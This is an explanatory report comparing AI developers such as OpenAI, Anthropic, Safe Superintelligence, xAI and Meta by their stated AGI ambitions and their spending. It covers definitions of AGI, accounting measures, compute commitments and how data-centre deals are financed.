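# How AI developers differ in ambition and investment, by company and country

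## How ambition and investment are defined and measured

Companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) differ widely in what they want from it and how much they spend on it. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, wants to build machines that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Other companies want a better search engine or software to sell to banks. Budgets range from hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres and chips to a tiny fraction of that. Companies with more ambitious goals often have larger budgets, but not reliably enough to infer one from the other.

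A company follows a transformative strategy when its stated goal is human-level or superhuman AI and it treats products as a step towards that goal. It follows a business-first strategy when it funds AI to the extent that AI serves its current products and customers. The difference is clearest in projects with no expected customer. A transformative company may fund such a project, while a business-first company will want to identify a paying customer first.

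Ambition and spending are separate scales, so a company can be high or low on each. It can aim for human-level AI and spend enormous sums on it, or have the same aim but little money, which is roughly the position of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, can spend heavily on data centres because customers are waiting for capacity, whatever its executives think about superhuman AI. A company can also have both a modest goal and a modest budget. Most companies fall somewhere between these four cases, and some have changed position over time.

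### What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. These definitions are good enough for comparing companies, but the companies have their own, which differ enough to change what a promise about AGI or ASI means.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, this wording doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. If physical work such as plumbing counts, meeting the definition would require very capable robots. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers,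 uses AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A system could meet this definition but not OpenAI's, since matching the median person on cognitive tasks is easier than outperforming people across most of the economy.

Definitions of superintelligence vary at least as widely, so two companies that both say they are pursuing it may have quite different systems in mind. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They illustrate the scale with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A system that only matched human experts on every task would fall between their definitions of AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI). Microsoft has promoted "humanist superintelligence", which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes as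 going far beyond human performance while keeping the technology tied to a clear purpose "in service of people". That description is partly about control, and it doesn't specify how far beyond human performance the system must go.

Part of the confusion about what counts as AGI comes from conflating generality with level of intelligence. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates the two, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By some older definitions, which require only generality, AGI arrived several years ago.

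Microsoft, OpenAI's main early backer, held commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that would lapse once AGI existed, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by level of ability, but a 2023 agreement between the companies defined it, according to press reports, as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. Willison (2026), who traces the changes in wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reads this as the end of the AGI clause.

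### How to read a company's ambition

Outsiders cannot observe a company's intentions, so they have to infer them from evidence of uneven quality: its charter, its executives' statements, the research teams it sets up and what it gives up to pursue the goal.

A company's charter is a reasonable place to start when measuring its ambition, since employees and critics can cite it when they challenge management. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. An ordinary business would not offer to abandon its market to a rival, so the promise suggests that its writers cared about something besides sales. But it requires nothing of OpenAI until somebody invokes it, and it leaves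 the specifics to case-by-case agreements. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive set out five newer principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and none of them includes this pledge. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts before going further.

Executives' statements are the most plentiful evidence of ambition and probably the worst. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was eager to present AGI as imminent, but by August he was saying that the term was not useful. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes this as part of a wider retreat from the word. In October OpenAI signed a contract for an additional $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. In September 2026, at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press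 briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Anyone who judged OpenAI's ambition by its vocabulary would have lowered their estimate just before the company made one of the largest commitments in its history. Counting how often executives say "superintelligence" on calls with investors has the same problem.

A company's research teams are better evidence of its ambition than broad promises are, because staff cost money and leave traces that outsiders can find. The relevant details include whom the company hires, whom those researchers report to, and whether they have to deliver a product. Dated targets are also useful. In a 2026 note, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, estimated that AI systems would carry out a significant part of the company's research by March 2028. Outsiders may be able to check that estimate, unlike a promise to benefit humanity.

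Sacrifices are the strongest evidence of a company's goals when they last. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would mean "changing our focus", and it chose to license its technology to Microsoft instead. It later built products after all, and ChatGPT became one of the most widely used in the world. This does not prove that its goal changed. Brockman and Sutskever's *The OpenAI Mission* had already explained a new legal structure as a way to raise more capital for building safe AGI, and products can serve the same purpose. But outsiders would find it hard to tell a company that sells products for this purpose from one that talks about AGI to promote its products.

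### Whether AGI talk is promotion

Some critics think the second description is the right one. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI is a case of "deep hype". With ordinary hype, people find out whether the product works once it ships. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at such a distant, undefined time that nobody can check the promise now, which sustains attention and investment for much longer. Because the promise isn't tied to a particular application, it can also appeal to many kinds of investor and be revised after a disappointment. In this account, deep hype makes regulation look obsolete and presents private companies as the rightful stewards of the future.

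The record gives this argument some support. Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to the Australian Computer Society's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* points out that OpenAI published the note by Altman and Pachocki, which promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", on the day it filed confidential papers for a stock market listing. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AGI projects, followed Brockman in declaring that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither executive named a definition, test or threshold.

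By September 2026, nothing in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on a declaration of AGI, so Brockman's announcement also had no contractual consequences. Under the October 2025 terms, a declaration that passed the expert panel would have ended OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft a reason to want the declaration checked. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the report of this exchange and concludes that AGI is now a marketing term.

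Belsunces Gonçalves bases the deep-hype argument on a theoretical reading of statements by AGI's promoters, and does not measure how much money those statements brought in. A motive to exaggerate also does not show that someone is insincere, because people who really expect AGI would also want to raise money for it and would probably say much the same things to investors.

An action is good evidence of a transformative goal if it would be a mistake for a company that only wanted better products. Examples include keeping scarce chips for long-range research while paying customers wait, and signing contracts that current revenue cannot cover. Altman concedes that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird. A data centre on its own is weaker evidence. It shows that the company expects demand for computing power, but it can serve advertisements and office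 software just as well as a search for superintelligence. The source of the money also matters, because executives who spend a company's own profits have more to lose than executives who spend what investors gave them for this purpose.

### How to read a company's spending

AI spending is hard to isolate, even though accountants already record it. They prepare accounts for other purposes, and AI spending appears in several different places.

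Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over the years they last, as depreciation, so profit falls gradually even when the company spends the cash quickly. Research spending covers researchers' pay and the computing power they use, for AI and everything else the company studies. It also includes depreciation on research equipment, so adding research spending to capex counts some chips twice.

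A company can also use assets it does not buy. With a finance lease, it takes on an asset for most of the asset's useful life and records both the asset and a debt. Only some companies include new finance leases in the capex figure they announce. When a company rents computing power, it pays a cloud provider for use and records an ordinary running cost. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy or lease capacity later, which is not yet in capex. For example, in October 2025 OpenAI contracted to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

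Capital intensity is capex divided by revenue over the same period, which gives an idea of how heavy a company's spending is for its size. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex, though some companies also subtract items such as lease repayments. It shows how much cash is left to pay for more investment.

Take an invented company, Alder, with $100 billion of revenue a year and $45 billion of cash from operations. This year it does the following:

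- It spends $20 billion on AI chips and $10 billion on data centres to house them.
- It spends $6 billion on warehouses and offices.
- It takes on a finished data centre worth $10 billion under a finance lease, and repays $1 billion of that debt.
- It rents $4 billion of computing power from a cloud provider to train models. This is part of a research budget of $20 billion.
- It signs a contract for $50 billion of further capacity, with payments to start next year.

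| Measure | Alder's figure |
|---|---|
| Yearly depreciation on the new chips (over 5 years) and data centres (over 20) | $4.5 billion |
| Research spending | $20 billion |
| Capex | $36 billion |
| Capex plus the new finance lease | $46 billion |
| Purchase commitment | $50 billion |
| All AI capacity bought, leased, rented or promised | $94 billion |
| Capital intensity | 36% |
| Free cash flow | $9 billion, or $8 billion after lease repayments |

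A journalist could truthfully write that Alder's AI build-out lowers its annual profit by $4.5 billion, or that Alder has spent nearly a year's revenue on AI. If Alder had $400 billion of revenue, the same $36 billion of spending would give a capital intensity of 9% and attract little attention.

Now suppose Alder rents the chips and data centres it would have bought, on a five-year contract at $8 billion a year. Its capex drops from $36 billion to $6 billion, all of it for warehouses and offices, and its capital intensity drops to 6%. Cash from operations falls to $37 billion because rent is a running cost, but free cash flow rises from $9 billion to $31 billion. Alder looks thrifty by these measures, but it trains the same models on the same chips and owes another $32 billion over the next four years. Start-ups usually rent too, so their capex is small and the evidence of their spending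 is in their contracts.

A company that delivers parcels can have a huge capex figure that includes a lot of spending on warehouses unrelated to AI. Cloud companies' capex is harder to interpret. If Alder lets half of its new data centres to other developers, only half of the $30 billion supports its own AI, and companies rarely publish the split. Industry totals can also count money twice, because a developer's contract and its cloud provider's capex may pay for the same chips. This happens when a total includes both OpenAI's commitment to Azure and Microsoft's spending on data centres.

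Higher chip prices can also raise capex without adding computing power. If chips become 25% more expensive, Alder pays $25 billion for chips that would have cost $20 billion, and its capex rises to $41 billion. Differences in fiscal years also distort comparisons, especially when spending is growing fast. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta end their fiscal years in December, Microsoft in June, Apple in September, and Alibaba and SoftBank in March. When spending doubles every year, a fiscal year that ends six months later includes about 40% more spending, so two companies that spend the same amounts at the same time can report very different annual totals.

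Audited accounts are still the best evidence of investment. Large listed companies have to publish them, and the kinds of errors they contain are known. An announced plan to invest a round sum over several years is weaker evidence because the company can slow or cancel it.

### Earlier surveys of AGI projects

Before AI developers spent as much as they do now, researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to list every AGI project. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most were at universities or companies, and most were based in the United States. The stated goal tended to be advancing knowledge for academic projects and benefiting humanity for corporate ones.

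Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the exercise with a broader search in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They searched the web, scholarly databases, the start-up directory Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, mostly in English, and counted a project as active if it had shown any visible update in the previous three years. They sorted projects by institution, country, stated goal, size and a few other attributes. They found 72 active projects in 37 countries, including 32 projects based in the United States and five in China.

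The rise from 45 to 72 projects is mostly a result of better searching. When the researchers applied their new methods to 2017, they found that at least 70 projects had been active that year. The mix of institutions did change between 2017 and 2020, with projects at private companies rising from 32 to 39 and those at universities falling from 21 to 15.

The survey illustrates the limits of measuring ambition by stated goals. The researchers recorded only explicit statements. Thirty-eight projects said they wanted to benefit humanity and 26 had intellectual goals. Three stated profit as a goal, although 45 of the 72 were at for-profit companies. Baum had remarked of the 2017 results that many of the companies that did not mention profit presumably seek it. The researchers also kept a separate list of projects that professed a focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it, so unsupported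 claims of working on AGI were being made well before the present boom.

Inclusion in the survey also depended on what projects said about their goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There was too much deep learning work to cover all of it. The survey included Tencent's AI laboratory but not Alibaba or Apple.

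The surveys contained very little information about money. The researchers judged size mainly by the number of full-time staff and used funding as one of several secondary signs, because funding and computing power were "often not publicly reported". Four projects were in the top class, "large", in 2020: OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. That class began at about 50 people and had no upper limit, so it would have included both a laboratory with 50 researchers and one with 5,000 researchers and a $30 billion data centre.

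## OpenAI and Anthropic: start-ups that commit money before they earn it

OpenAI's 2018 charter said that OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" to build AGI, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society. A company that takes this seriously has to keep up with its best-funded rival, whatever that costs. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was spending about twice what its customers paid it.

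It also has to spend early. Data centres take a year or more to build, so a developer must order computing power before it knows how many customers it will have. An established company can cover a bad guess with profits from its other products, but a start-up has to raise the money from outside. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021. It has the same problem but has handled it somewhat differently.

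### From Stargate to $1.4 trillion

In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres in the United States. Its partners were the cloud and software company Oracle and two investors, SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

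By early November 2025 OpenAI had made larger commitments, agreeing to buy about $300 billion of computing services from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specialises in AI. Altman then put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and said he expected annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025.

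The four cloud contracts add up to about $610 billion. Much of the rest probably came from plans to install chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. The companies announced these plans in gigawatts of electrical power instead of dollars, and some were not yet binding. Nvidia, for example, had signed only a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. In early 2026, Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares instead.

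In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a lower target of about $600 billion for spending on computing power by 2030. Citing the Financial Times, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI's July presentation for a computing deal put spending on computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. Stan cautions that the July figure may cover more kinds of spending than the February one.

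The $1.4 trillion and $856 billion totals cover different periods, so the fall from one to the other does not necessarily mean that OpenAI is cutting back. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, and $856 billion over five years is $171 billion. The July figure is a forecast, so OpenAI could still cancel any part it has not yet signed for.

### How fast OpenAI's revenue must grow

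OpenAI's revenue reached $13.07 billion in 2025. It spent $34 billion that year, according to audited accounts reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Its operating loss was therefore about $21 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of sales. Zitron reports a total loss of $38.5 billion, so a large part of that total came from items outside normal operations.

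OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its operating loss grew more slowly, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, or $1.09 per dollar of sales. These losses exclude staff pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on one in the Wall Street Journal.

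In the July presentation, OpenAI forecast revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, which requires growth of about 77% a year. At that steady rate, OpenAI would take in about $760 billion from 2026 to 2030, less than the $856 billion it expects to spend on computing power alone. OpenAI forecast that it would spend $278 billion more cash than it generated over the five years.

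If revenue grew by 50% a year instead, still extraordinary for a company of this size, it would reach $182 billion in 2030 and total about $475 billion over the five years. With the same spending, OpenAI's cash shortfall would double, growing by roughly $285 billion. The company could cut its orders, but only where its contracts allow.

The forecast for 2026 looks reachable. First-quarter revenue was roughly $5.7 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, so OpenAI had about $22 billion after nine months and needs less than $14 billion in the last three. Later years are much harder to judge, and OpenAI's recent record with such figures is poor. In October it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

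Investors have covered the gap so far. In a round that closed in March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. By November it had collected the first $11 billion of another round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had put off its stock market listing until 2027. The $278 billion that OpenAI expects to use up by 2030 is more than double what it has raised in these two rounds, so it will have to get more money from investors or lenders even if everything goes to plan.

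### Who builds, who borrows and who pays if demand falls short

OpenAI doesn't pay for most of its data centres up front. At the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the buildings and borrowed from JPMorgan to construct them. Oracle leased the site for 15 years and agreed to fill it with about $40 billion of Nvidia chips, the Financial Times reported in May 2025. OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings and would have to find another customer for the chips.

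Anthropic's contracts are better documented. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in the United States. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by a research institute, traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. The chips and the buildings have separate financing:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than one gigawatt of computer systems for five years. They use TPUs, Google's own AI chips.
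2. A company set up only for this deal, known as a special purpose vehicle, arranges to borrow $34.5 billion from investors. The lenders include funds managed by the investment firm Apollo.
3. The vehicle buys the systems in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.
4. At five sites, other single-purpose companies borrow a total of $15.2 billion to construct data centres.
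5. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the finished buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic.

Anthropic gets the chips without having $35 billion in cash, and the lenders get a claim on five years of rent. The lenders' main worry is that Anthropic might stop paying, so Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply TPUs, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to about $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion is junior debt, which Broadcom doesn't cover and which is repaid after the rest.

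If Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the used systems sold for $12 billion, the senior lenders would receive the $12 billion and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $18 billion they were owed. The junior lenders would get nothing. If the systems sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would owe nothing and the junior lenders would recover $2 billion. The actual sums would be smaller, because Anthropic starts repaying before the last systems arrive.

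The junior lenders charge 8.5% interest, against 5.75% on most of the senior debt. Some of that difference compensates them for being repaid after the senior lenders, so Epoch AI treats the whole difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise.

Google has a similar role for the buildings. If Fluidstack misses rent at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can pay it and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. The developer, TeraWulf, has to finish the buildings at its own expense, so a construction delay hurts it first. A fall in demand for Claude hurts Anthropic first, then its suppliers, then the lenders.

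### How chip suppliers finance their own customers

Broadcom and Google earn more when Anthropic installs more TPUs, so they are helping to finance purchases of their own products. Other suppliers do this by investing directly, as Nvidia did with OpenAI. AMD has in effect offered OpenAI a discount in the form of shares. Under their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, if it installs enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rises far enough. The Singaporean state investor GIC announced that the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix had joined Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, which in turn has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to Inter Capital.

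Critics call such deals circular. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a start-up that spends it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but no outside money has come in. The start-up can earn money with the chips, but the chip maker has in effect swapped chips for shares, and its sales figures overstate demand from customers who pay with their own money.

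Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the principle of suppliers helping customers pay at the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2025. He argued that a gigawatt of capacity costs roughly $50 billion, too much for a company with $10 billion of revenue, so a supplier that has cash and wants the sale can reasonably help. But he warned that a company could overextend itself by making so many such deals that it needed $200 billion a year of revenue by 2027 or 2028.

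Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power at leading developers. Investors lent Anthropic's partners far more than its revenue at the time seemed to justify, and they want to lend more. The news site Forkast counts $71 billion of debt for chips leased to Anthropic, about half of it in a second deal that was still preliminary. But these investors were lending while demand was soaring. If Anthropic ran short of customers, Broadcom would have to pay out on its guarantee to lenders, and it might well be less able to do so because its other AI customers could be cutting their orders too.

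### Amodei's argument about when to buy

At the same event Amodei explained why these orders are so hard to size. A lab has to order computing power a year or two ahead, and it loses customers to competitors if it orders too little. If it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it and, in the extreme case, goes bankrupt. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then between $8 billion and $10 billion, and Amodei did not know whether it would be $20 billion or $50 billion a year later. He planned for the lower end and suggested that some competitors were taking too much risk.

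Suppose a lab is sure that next year's demand will be either $20 billion or $50 billion. Each dollar of computing power supports two dollars of sales, and the lab has $5 billion of other costs. It can order $10 billion of computing power, enough to meet the lower demand, or $25 billion, enough to meet the higher. If it orders too little, it may be able to rent more at short notice for 50% more than the normal price.

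| Order | If demand is $20 billion | If demand is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, turning extra customers away | $5 billion profit | $5 billion profit |
| $10 billion, renting the rest at short notice | $5 billion profit | $12.5 billion profit |
| $25 billion | $10 billion loss | $20 billion profit |

If the two cases are equally likely, the large order makes $5 billion on average. That is no better than ordering little and turning customers away, and it would bankrupt a lab with $8 billion in the bank half the time. Ordering little and renting the rest makes $8.75 billion on average. The large order does better than this only if the chance of high demand is above two in three, or above one in two if short-term capacity costs double the normal price.

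A lab's goal also affects how much computing power it orders. A lab that expects AGI soon and thinks it must be the first to build it cares less about next year's profit, because it can use the computing power for research even if no customer wants it. Such a lab may order $25 billion worth at a risk of loss that an ordinary business would refuse. It can also survive a larger mistake if its investors share its expectations and keep funding it.

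Anthropic's expectations are similar to OpenAI's, so its greater caution in December 2025 did not come from a smaller goal. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, and in a 2024 essay he described it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could arrive as early as 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the core business plan as using AI to build better AI. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company added in an amended version of the prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

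### Whether Anthropic still follows the argument

Demand in 2026 exceeded both of Amodei's figures. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualised.

| 2026, in billions of dollars | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | about −7.0 | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | −10.1 | 11.6 | 1.0 |
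| Third quarter | 10.0 | −10.9 | 17.0 | −0.6 |

The table makes OpenAI's results look better relative to Anthropic's, because Anthropic's include the cost of pay in shares. Excluding that pay and some charitable charges, Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was 15% of revenue in the third quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). But the table also makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic counts sales that its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

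Anthropic ended up with too little computing power because it planned for the lower end. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it orders years ahead. Anthropic doesn't say how much more. If short-term capacity cost 50% more, as in the example above, long-term contracts would have saved about $1.7 billion and turned the quarter's operating loss into a profit. Even that amount would be small compared with OpenAI's quarterly losses. Mowshowitz calculates that in October Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

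Anthropic has since ordered much more. In September 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reported commitments of $518 billion. In early November, Anthropic disclosed purchase and lease commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026).

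These commitments would barely show in the measures that investors use for established companies. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's capex was $482 million in the first half of 2026 and its free cash flow was about $3.45 billion. From those two figures alone, Anthropic would look like a software company that spends little.

Anthropic looks able to meet its commitments for the next year. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that it then raised $81.3 billion in November, in the largest stock market listing on record. Together, these funds would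 cover the year's payments about three times over, even without any sales.

The longer contracts leave less room for error. Anthropic expects nearly half of the total, or about $440 billion, to come due by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, it would take in about $290 billion by then. Together with its $228 billion of available money, that would cover the computing bill and leave a little under $80 billion, or about $18 billion a year, for salaries and everything else. In the second quarter those other costs ran at about $20 billion a year, although that included some pay in shares. So without revenue growth, Anthropic would reach the end of 2030 with almost nothing left and more than $450 billion still to pay.

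Anthropic therefore needs some growth, but much less than OpenAI does. If Anthropic's revenue grew by about 20% a year, it would cover the computing bill to the end of 2030, but no other costs. To keep earning about two dollars in revenue for each dollar it spends on computing power, as it did in the second quarter, Anthropic would need growth of nearly 60% a year. OpenAI needs 77% a year to meet its own forecast, and would still run short of cash.

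The contracts also give Anthropic some flexibility, as about $213.8 billion of the total is in agreements that it can end or that depend on conditions, according to AdValorem. Its customers have far more flexibility. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of them pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. In June they had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Competition is also pushing prices down. Discounts and cheaper new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

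The 2026 commitments barely fit Amodei's argument. Anthropic can survive several years without growth, which is a reasonable interpretation of planning for the lower end, but it would have to renegotiate to survive a large and lasting fall in revenue. It also has far more to lose than when Amodei made the argument. Its commitments have grown faster than its sales. In November 2025, the $50 billion plan and a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft equalled about nine years of revenue, not counting a deal for Google's chips worth tens of billions. A year later, its commitments equalled 13 years of revenue, even though revenue was much higher.

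### Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Safe Superintelligence has a larger goal than either company and no product to sell. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 solely to build a safe superintelligence. By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and it depends entirely on investors willing to wait for a return. With no customers, it can buy computing power when its researchers need it, so it largely avoids Amodei's problem of guessing demand.

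Sutskever argued in November 2025 that Safe Superintelligence's smaller budget was less of a handicap than it looked, because larger developers use much of their computing power to serve customers. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, according to Kahn. That research spending was three times what Safe Superintelligence had raised by late 2025. If superintelligence mostly requires scale, Safe Superintelligence is far behind. It needs a better idea that works on a small budget, which its founders say they are looking for.

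xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 to "understand the universe", has an owner with other income. Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026 and raised $75 billion in its own stock market listing in June. SpaceX can pay for data centres from launches, satellite internet and the sale of shares in the whole group, so a bad year for xAI's chatbot, Grok, need not bankrupt it. Its shareholders carry the risk instead, including those who mainly wanted to own a rocket company.

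SpaceX can also rent out computing power that xAI doesn't need. It rents capacity in two clusters of data centres to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic can therefore drop the order if demand falls. SpaceX earns $15 billion a year from the deal, but it gives a direct competitor the use of chips that xAI could have used for research. A company that believed it was in a close race to superintelligence would be reluctant to do that, unless it had more chips than its researchers could use.

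## Meta: an advertising company in pursuit of superintelligence

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, could also make money by letting competitors use its chips. In July 2026 its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that other companies were offering to buy its computing power for much more than Meta had paid. He added in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that Meta may accept some offers but that it would be "foolish" to sell everything for a short-term profit. Turning down money for scarce chips suggests a transformative strategy, but Zuckerberg also gave the ordinary business reason that selling AI services earns a higher margin than selling computing power.

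Advertising brought in 98% of Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can rent spare computing capacity to their cloud customers, but Meta only began to build a cloud business in 2026. It has to recover the cost of most of its data centres through its own apps.

### From Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, and developers were disappointed. Meta had advertised a high rank on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, but the rank belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which developers could not download. Meta also postponed the largest model in the family.

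In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work, which Zuckerberg reorganised as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Over the summer Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple, with some offers reportedly worth more than $100 million. It also hired Daniel Gross, co-founder and chief executive of Safe Superintelligence. An advertising company would not normally need to pay this much to improve its feeds, so the hiring is stronger evidence than the laboratory's name that Meta has a larger goal.

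In a public letter on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own aims. He contrasted this with the approach of developers who wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. He described who should control superintelligence and what people might do with it, but did not say what level of ability would count as superintelligence.

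Meta began releasing its new Muse models in April 2026. In September it launched a personal agent, also called Muse, which can shop, book appointments and work with a user's email and calendar. Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg calls Meta's first frontier model, followed in October. Meta's leaders say the model matches those behind ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal problems, according to 凤凰网's *Meta财报炸场，AI助手六周狂揽千万用户* (2026).

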